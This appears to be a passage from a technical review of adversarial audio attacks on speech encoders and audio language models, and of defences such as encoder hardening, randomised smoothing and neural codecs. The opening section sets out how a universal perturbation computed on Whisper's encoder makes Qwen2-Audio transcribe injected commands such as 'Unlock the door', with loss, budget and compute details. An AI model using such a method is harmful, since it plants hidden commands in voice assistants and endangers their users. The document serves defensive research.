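Developers also reuse Whisper's encoder in audio language models, which answer spoken questions or follow spoken instructions. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) attacks one such model, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, and identifies its encoder as the one from Whisper Large v3. The attacker has the encoder's weights and gradients but no access to the language model that receives its output.

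The attacker first synthesises a recording of the chosen command and computes its representation, H. The next step is to search for a single perturbation δ that brings the representation of any recording x close to H. The loss is

(1/L) Σ_t [ 1 − cos(E_t(x + δ), H_t) ]

where E_t is the encoder's vector at position t and L is the number of positions. Ziv and colleagues ran 30,000 rounds on LibriSpeech, capping the change to each sample at 0.02. At the speed they report, this takes about an hour on one workstation graphics card. They then added δ to 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections.

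| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking calls | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Difficult LibriSpeech recordings | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise under the same cap never succeeded. Success means the system's transcription matched the command exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and, for "Hey Qwen", spellings such as "quinn". This is a much stricter standard than the word-level scores for transfer between self-supervised models, but meeting it doesn't show that an assistant would act on the command.

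Ziv and colleagues' perturbation may also be fairly loud. Olivier and colleagues used a similar cap, 0.015, and their perturbations averaged 30 dB, but they also penalised total energy. Ziv and colleagues imposed only the cap, so their perturbation could have much more energy.

A language model made little difference here, even though it is better able than Whisper's own decoder to correct implausible words. Context helps when only part of the representation is damaged. This attack replaces the whole representation with one close to that of a clearly spoken command, so little correct context remains.

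The experiment doesn't quite settle whether an attacker could work from OpenAI's public release alone, because Ziv and colleagues don't distinguish between the released encoder and the copy inside Qwen2-Audio. The two would differ if Qwen's developers had trained the copy further. Nafez and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on Whisper also work on fine-tuned copies of it, but they didn't test targeted attacks.

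### Transfer between other audio encoders

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether encoder attacks transfer between models that answer questions about videos. VideoLLaMA2 uses BEATs, a self-supervised encoder for general audio that takes spectrogram-like features as input, while Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni use Whisper-style encoders. The attack adds the same ten-second perturbation to every soundtrack, repeating it as needed, and is designed to lower the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed representations.

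On VideoLLaMA2, this changed 89% of the previously correct answers. The next table gives the similarity remaining on each encoder, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. PANNs, a separate audio classifier, served only as a target.

| Attack computed on | Tested on VideoLLaMA2 | Tested on Qwen 2.5 Omni | Tested on Qwen 3 Omni | Tested on PANNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
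| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

Hussain and colleagues conclude that these attacks don't transfer between architectures. The text accompanying the table mixes up its rows and columns, but on either reading only the attack on VideoLLaMA2 tests transfer well. The attack on Qwen 3 Omni barely moved Qwen's own encoder, so its failure on other models would be weak evidence. As the table is laid out here, that attack moved VideoLLaMA2's encoder further than Qwen's.

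The attack on VideoLLaMA2 suggests that attacks don't necessarily transfer strongly even when both encoders take spectrograms as input. This is weak evidence that input format doesn't fully explain why attacks don't carry over to Whisper, since VideoLLaMA2's audio encoder, BEATs, also differs from the Qwen encoders in its training.

The same perturbation raised Whisper Large v2's WER by 96 points, but it was louder than the original audio, with about 1.5 times its energy. Hussain and colleagues infer that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of the distortion, but their figures fit this poorly. A perturbation designed to draw attention away from the video had about 1.3 times the energy of the audio and added only 10 points. Another, which combined all their objectives, had about 4.2 times the energy and added 49. The shape of the encoder attack therefore seems to affect Whisper's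 errors as well, so some of the increase may be genuine transfer.

### What a deployer gains by choosing Whisper

Choosing Whisper over wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT gives a developer good protection against faint, untargeted perturbations made for those two encoders. Louder ones can still succeed, as Jin and colleagues' attack on Whisper did at 8.8 dB.

Whisper is protected because the proxy model used to prepare the noise differs from the target, so a wav2vec 2.0 system is protected about as well against noise prepared for Whisper. Choosing either model doesn't help once the attacker uses a proxy from the same family, and both families are free to download. Fine-tuning the target privately doesn't restore the protection.

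Keeping the choice of model secret would make the attacker's work harder, but an attacker who can read a few transcripts could often guess which model family to use as the proxy. Whisper normally produces punctuated text with capital letters, while a typical wav2vec 2.0 recogniser produces unpunctuated text and, without a language model, phonetic misspellings.

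## Making the encoder itself more robust

If an attacker has the right weights, the only protection is a model that is harder to fool. Developers usually apply adversarial training one task at a time. They compute perturbations against the whole system, update the encoder along with the head, and start again for the next task, which gives up much of the benefit of sharing an encoder. The alternative is to harden the shared encoder once, before anyone has chosen a task, so that later systems inherit its protection just as they now inherit its weaknesses.

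In 2026, Mousavi and colleagues hardened the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM on unlabelled speech, using perturbed recordings only in this step. They then trained a head for each task in the ordinary way and adjusted it to widen its margins.

### The hardening objective

For each training recording x, the method looks for the perturbation δ that most disturbs the encoder's hidden layers, then updates the weights to reduce the disturbance. The disturbance of layer ℓ is

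d_ℓ = [ 1 / (T D σ_ℓ²) ] Σ_t ‖h_t^ℓ(x + δ) − h_t^ℓ(x)‖₂²

Here h_t^ℓ is the vector that layer ℓ produces at position t, T is the number of positions and D is the length of each vector. The constant σ_ℓ² is the average squared value of that layer's output in the original encoder, measured on clean speech. Dividing by it puts all the layers on the same scale.

Nobody knows yet which layers a future task will use, so the method combines all L of them into one score:

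S(d) = (1/β) log[ (1/L) Σ_ℓ exp(β d_ℓ) ]

The constant β controls how much the worst layer counts. As β approaches zero, S approaches the plain average, and as β grows, S approaches the maximum. Mousavi and colleagues set β to 30. At that value, two layers at 0.1 and 0.5 give an S of 0.48, compared with an average of 0.3.

That figure understates the effect on training, because each layer's share of the gradient is proportional to exp(β d_ℓ). The layer at 0.5 gets about 160,000 times the weight of the layer at 0.1. Once the two have fallen to 0.05 and 0.01, the ratio is only about 3. The gradient therefore comes mostly from the worst layer early in training and is spread more evenly across layers later.

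A second term, P(x), keeps the encoder from reaching a perfect score by producing the same vectors for every recording. It is the average over all layers of the normalised squared distance between the new encoder's output for the clean recording and the original encoder's output for it. The full objective is

minimise over θ: E_x[ max_δ S(d) + λ P(x) ], subject to an SNR of at least 30 dB

where θ stands for the encoder's weights, E_x is the average over training recordings and λ is 0.2. The search for δ takes ten rounds of projected gradient ascent, so it resembles the displacement attack applied to every layer at once. Training made three passes over 100 hours of Common Voice recordings, without using their transcripts.

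### Why protecting the last layer is not enough

A simpler method would stabilise only the encoder's final output. *Mousavi and colleagues* note that this works for CLIP, an image encoder whose users take only that output. In the SUPERB arrangement, however, each task learns its own weights α_ℓ for mixing the layers. If the weights are non-negative and add up to one, and r_ℓ is the movement of layer ℓ's time average in normalised units, then

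‖Σ α_ℓ r_ℓ‖₂ ≤ Σ α_ℓ ‖r_ℓ‖₂ ≤ max_ℓ ‖r_ℓ‖₂ ≤ max_ℓ √d_ℓ

The final expression doesn't contain α, so when the most affected layer's output changes only a little, every mixture of layers does too, whatever the task. A limit on the change in the last layer covers only tasks that use that layer alone.

Suppose a three-layer encoder is trained for robustness only at its last layer, and an attack can still move the three layers' outputs by up to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. The representation for a task that weights the layers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 could then move by up to 0.76. If training had instead limited the movement of every layer to 0.3, no task's weighted average could move by more than 0.3.

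The measurements on wav2vec 2.0 fit this argument. Of the versions tested, training on the last layer alone produced the smallest movement in that layer but the largest in most earlier layers. The next table compares four versions of the objective with the undefended encoder. The results are averages over four tasks, measured before any widening of margins.

| Hardening objective | Movement under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
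|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | −37.5% | −3.0 points | +22.6 points |
| Plain average of all layers | −72.9% | −2.2 points | +39.3 points |
| All layers, without P | −93.2% | −20.8 points | +13.5 points |
| Full objective | −81.8% | −2.1 points | +43.8 points |

Most of the improvement over last-layer training comes from including the other layers, and emphasizing the worst layer adds another 4.5 points. Removing P produces the steadiest representations but by far the worst clean accuracy, so a steady representation is useful only if it still carries the information the tasks need.

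Gradient ascent may miss a perturbation that moves some layer further, so the maximum d_ℓ found in a test may be too low and the inequality doesn't certify the result.

### Widening the margins

The model's answer can't change if the encoder's representation moves less than its distance to the nearest decision boundary. Hardening the encoder reduces how far the representation moves, and the remaining step increases its distance to the boundary.

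The developer freezes the hardened encoder, trains the layer weights and a linear head on clean recordings, then freezes the layer weights as well. Only the head changes after that. Ordinary training has no direct control over distances, because doubling all the head's weights doubles every difference between scores without moving a single boundary. Mousavi and colleagues therefore reward distance explicitly:

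minimise L_CE − λ₂ m_τ, with m_τ = −τ log Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j / τ)

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and m_j is the distance to the boundary between the correct class y and a rival class j. m_τ is a smooth version of the smallest of these distances. The parameter values are λ₂ = 2 and τ = 0.1. The smooth version raised robust accuracy on wav2vec 2.0 by 4.2 points, while the exact minimum raised it by only 1.7. The exact minimum may have done less well because it responds to only one rival at a time.

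Training the head on perturbed recordings gives about 2.7 points more robust accuracy than widening the margins, but about 2.1 points less accuracy on clean recordings.

### Results on four tasks

Without a defence, the three encoders had robust accuracies between 0.5% and 7.5%. Hardening raised robust accuracy for all twelve combinations of encoder and task, by 46.4 points on average, and wider margins added another 4.0 points. Together they lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for wav2vec 2.0 at 30 dB.

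| Task | Undefended | Hardened, with wider margins | Adversarial training for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 95.2% / 5.5% | 92.3% / 67.4% | 91.0% / 82.9% |
| Intent classification | 94.1% / 2.7% | 91.6% / 66.7% | 90.8% / 77.5% |
| Speaker identification | 87.6% / 0.5% | 83.6% / 37.7% | 82.1% / 53.0% |
| Emotion recognition | 67.5% / 0.8% | 64.0% / 29.6% | 62.6% / 38.7% |

These tests are demanding because the attacker has access to the hardened encoder, the layer weights and the head. Robust accuracy is nearly three-quarters of clean accuracy on keywords and intents, but less than half on speakers and emotions. The rise from 0.8% on emotions is also less impressive than it seems, because a system that always named the same one of four equally common emotions would score 25% under any perturbation.

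Training separately for each task gives 12.7 points more robust accuracy on average than hardening the encoder once, as expected, since the training perturbations can target the task. The main argument for hardening once is that it takes less training time when the encoder is used for several tasks. On a single consumer graphics card, hardening takes 18.9 hours per encoder and widening the margins takes 0.37 hours per task, while task-specific adversarial training takes 10.7 hours per task. Hardening is therefore slightly faster for two tasks (19.6 hours against 21.4) and much faster for ten (22.6 hours against 107).

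HuBERT gained 51.0 points and WavLM 52.1, slightly more than wav2vec 2.0's 48.0, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one pretraining objective. When Mousavi and colleagues varied the noise from 24 to 36 dB for intent classification on wav2vec 2.0, the order of the methods stayed the same. However, they hardened each encoder only once. The variation they report comes from retraining the heads, so it doesn't show how much a second hardening run would differ.

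The loss of clean accuracy is modest compared with some results on images. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, cite a task-specific method that raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their own defence combines two adversarially tuned public encoders with a third that the developer trains on clean data from the task, and chooses between them by their confidence. Clean accuracy often improves, probably in part because the third encoder is trained on the task's own data. But the developer has to run three encoders, and the defence assumes an attacker who works from the public ones, which is much easier to defend against than the attacker in the table above.

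### From classification to speech recognition

Mousavi and colleagues did not test speech recognition, the task most of these attacks were designed for, and their results may not carry over to it.

Because d_ℓ averages over time, limiting it does not prevent a large movement in one place if the rest of the recording stays still. Suppose the root-mean-square movement is 0.2 in a five-second recording with 250 positions. If all of it falls on ten neighbouring positions, or 200 milliseconds, each of them can move by 0.2 × √25 = 1.0. The representation used by a classifier that averages over the recording would move by at most 0.04, but a CTC recogniser reads each position separately and could lose a word.

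Hardening the encoder may help. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned recognisers for Polish and found that perturbed recordings with more character errors also tended to have representations that moved further. But penalising that movement lowered the WER only slightly, and even their full defence, which also updates the recogniser on transcribed speech, did not stop an attacker who had the model's weights. A frozen encoder hardened without transcripts is unlikely to do better.

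Developers also usually fine-tune an encoder for speech recognition, while Mousavi and colleagues always froze it. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean recordings does nothing to preserve the hardening and might gradually undo it. The hardening also covers only small signals added to the waveform, so it may not help against the altered features in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*.

### A speech tokenizer trained on attacked audio

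Zhang, Mi and colleagues also train a shared component once, in their case a speech tokenizer called ROSETok. The first stage uses about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech with added Gaussian noise. ROSETok learns to reconstruct the clean audio, and its encoder learns to match Whisper's representations of it. A second stage continues training on 2,000 recordings perturbed by their own attack, which targets several encoders at once.

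To test the result, they connected several tokenizers to a small language model trained on clean recordings to identify the intent of a spoken command. StableToken is an earlier tokenizer designed to withstand noise. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Tokenizer | Clean | Gaussian noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, noise training only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
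| ROSETok, trained on attacked speech too | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken loses about one point under random noise and 62 points under the attack. Training on just 2,000 attacked recordings adds 15.5 points under attack but loses 3.6 points under noise.

These scores measure resistance to transferred attacks, because Zhang, Mi and colleagues never computed a perturbation on ROSETok itself. The test also used the same attack, on the same proxy models, as the second stage of training. ROSETok's 77.9 therefore can't be compared with the 66.7% that Mousavi and colleagues report for intent classification against an attacker who has all the weights.

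### Adding noise before transcription

A developer who can't retrain the encoder can change the input audio instead. Randomised smoothing adds fresh Gaussian noise to every recording. If the noise is much stronger than the attacker's perturbation, the noisy versions of the clean and perturbed recordings are statistically similar, so the model should give similar outputs for both. A classifier processes many noisy copies of a recording and returns the most common label.

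Voting on whole transcripts is difficult in speech recognition. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so they voted on words instead. They used ROVER, a tool that aligns the transcripts in time and picks the most common word at each position. Sixteen copies gave most of the benefit.

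The noise causes errors even on unattacked speech. The table shows WER on this speech at two noise levels, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Without added noise, the WER was 9.7% for DeepSpeech 2 and 5.7% for the transformer.

| Recogniser | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, noise only | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSpeech 2, fine-tuned on noisy speech | 11% | 16% |
| DeepSpeech 2, fine-tuned, with voting | 9% | 12% |
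| Transformer, noise only | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer, with a noise filter and voting | 8.1% | 15% |

Fine-tuning and voting reduce the loss of accuracy to a tolerable level, and the defence forces an attacker to use a louder perturbation. A targeted attack on the undefended DeepSpeech 2 succeeded at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB. Against the fine-tuned defence, it needed 14 dB at the lower noise level and 8 dB at the higher one. At 8 dB, the perturbation is easy to hear, with nine times the amplitude needed against the undefended model.

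Neither of these recognisers used self-supervised pretraining. The test on Whisper Base described earlier used σ = 0.02. When Olivier and Raj raised σ to 0.03, the clean WER almost doubled, to 18.9%, and the WER under a 35 dB attack also rose slightly, to 37.6%, because the added noise caused more errors than the extra protection from the attack prevented.

In 2022 Olivier and Raj called smoothing the only strong, principled defence that researchers had adapted to speech recognition. "Principled" refers to a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that, with probability p > 0.5, the smoothed recogniser's transcript stays within a given WER of some sentence. Then it still does so more than half the time for every perturbation with

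‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.99, the limit is 2.33σ. In a recording of 80,000 samples, the added noise has a length of about σ√80,000, or 283σ, so the guarantee covers only perturbations with less than 1% of the noise's amplitude. At σ = 0.01 the noise was 10 to 14 dB below the speech for most recordings. The guarantee therefore starts at an SNR of roughly 54 dB, far fainter than the attacks that matter here. Estimating p with confidence also takes thousands of passes through the recogniser. The protection at 20 or 30 dB is real in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

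### Neural codecs and attackers who know the defence

Compression is another way to remove a faint perturbation. Neural audio codecs encode speech with a series of codebooks, each of which approximates what the previous ones missed. With few codebooks, the codec discards detail that the recogniser needs, and with many it preserves the perturbation too. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* tested three codecs in front of Whisper Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base. The attacker in this first test computed the perturbations on the recogniser alone, without taking the codec into account. These are the WERs with a cap of 0.001 on the change to each sample:

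| Codec | Whisper Base | wav2vec 2.0 Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs (the last three) bring both recognisers close to their clean WERs of 5.3% and 3.9%. MP3 and Opus, both conventional formats, harm wav2vec 2.0 more than the attack does.

This test assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't allow for it. Developers can't count on that, because researchers publish defences with their code, and anyone who suspects a particular codec can download it and compute perturbations through it. A useful test therefore uses an adaptive attack, in which the attacker has access to both the model and the defence and can change the method to suit.

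Choosing a codebook entry gives no usable gradient, so an adaptive attacker needs a substitute. The common one is to run the real codec forwards but calculate gradients as if it had left the audio unchanged. Olivier and Raj did the same for the noise filter in their smoothing defence, and averaged each gradient over 16 noisy copies. Attacks on the neural codecs using this substitute appeared to fail completely. Even with a cap of 0.005, five times the earlier one, WER was only about 7% for Whisper and 5–7% for wav2vec 2.0.

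But the attack's loss had hardly changed during optimisation, a sign that the search was failing and that the codec might still be easy to defeat. A better substitute replaces the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries e_j:

w_j = exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ) / Σ_k exp(−‖r − e_k‖² / τ)

where r is the vector to encode. A high temperature τ spreads the weight over many entries. The attack lowers τ as it proceeds, so the average gradually approaches the codec's real choice, and the final test uses the unmodified codec. This attack did much more damage when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks, and it largely removed the advantage of the moderate settings. Because it used one temperature schedule for every codec, a tuned version could do more.

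The results for wav2vec 2.0 are probably also too favourable, because a weak attack on the recogniser makes any codec in front of it look better. With no codec and a cap of 0.02, the attack raised the model's WER to only 34.1%, although the noise was loud enough to lower an automatic quality score from 4.64 to 1.60. The displacement attack of 2022 did far more damage to a wav2vec 2.0 Base recogniser at 20 dB.

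The hardened encoders are also measurably less accurate when the attacker knows the defence. On intent classification, the hardened wav2vec 2.0 had an accuracy of 73.1% under a strong standard attack, about 5 points more than under the margin attack described earlier. It classified 66.7% of the recordings correctly under all four attacks, which is the figure in the table of results. Mousavi and colleagues also checked that more rounds and more starting points did no further damage, although all four of their attacks rely on gradients.

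An adaptive test is unnecessary when a defence already fails against an attacker who ignores it. Zhang, Mi and colleagues put two speech denoisers in front of VibeVoice-ASR, a recogniser they had not used to compute their perturbations. The denoisers reduced the WER from 103.9% to 42.9% and 37.8%, compared with 1.4% on clean speech. A diffusion model did best, reducing it to 21.6%. For Whisper, whose encoder they had used as a proxy to compute the perturbations, the WER stayed at 96.8% or higher with either denoiser.
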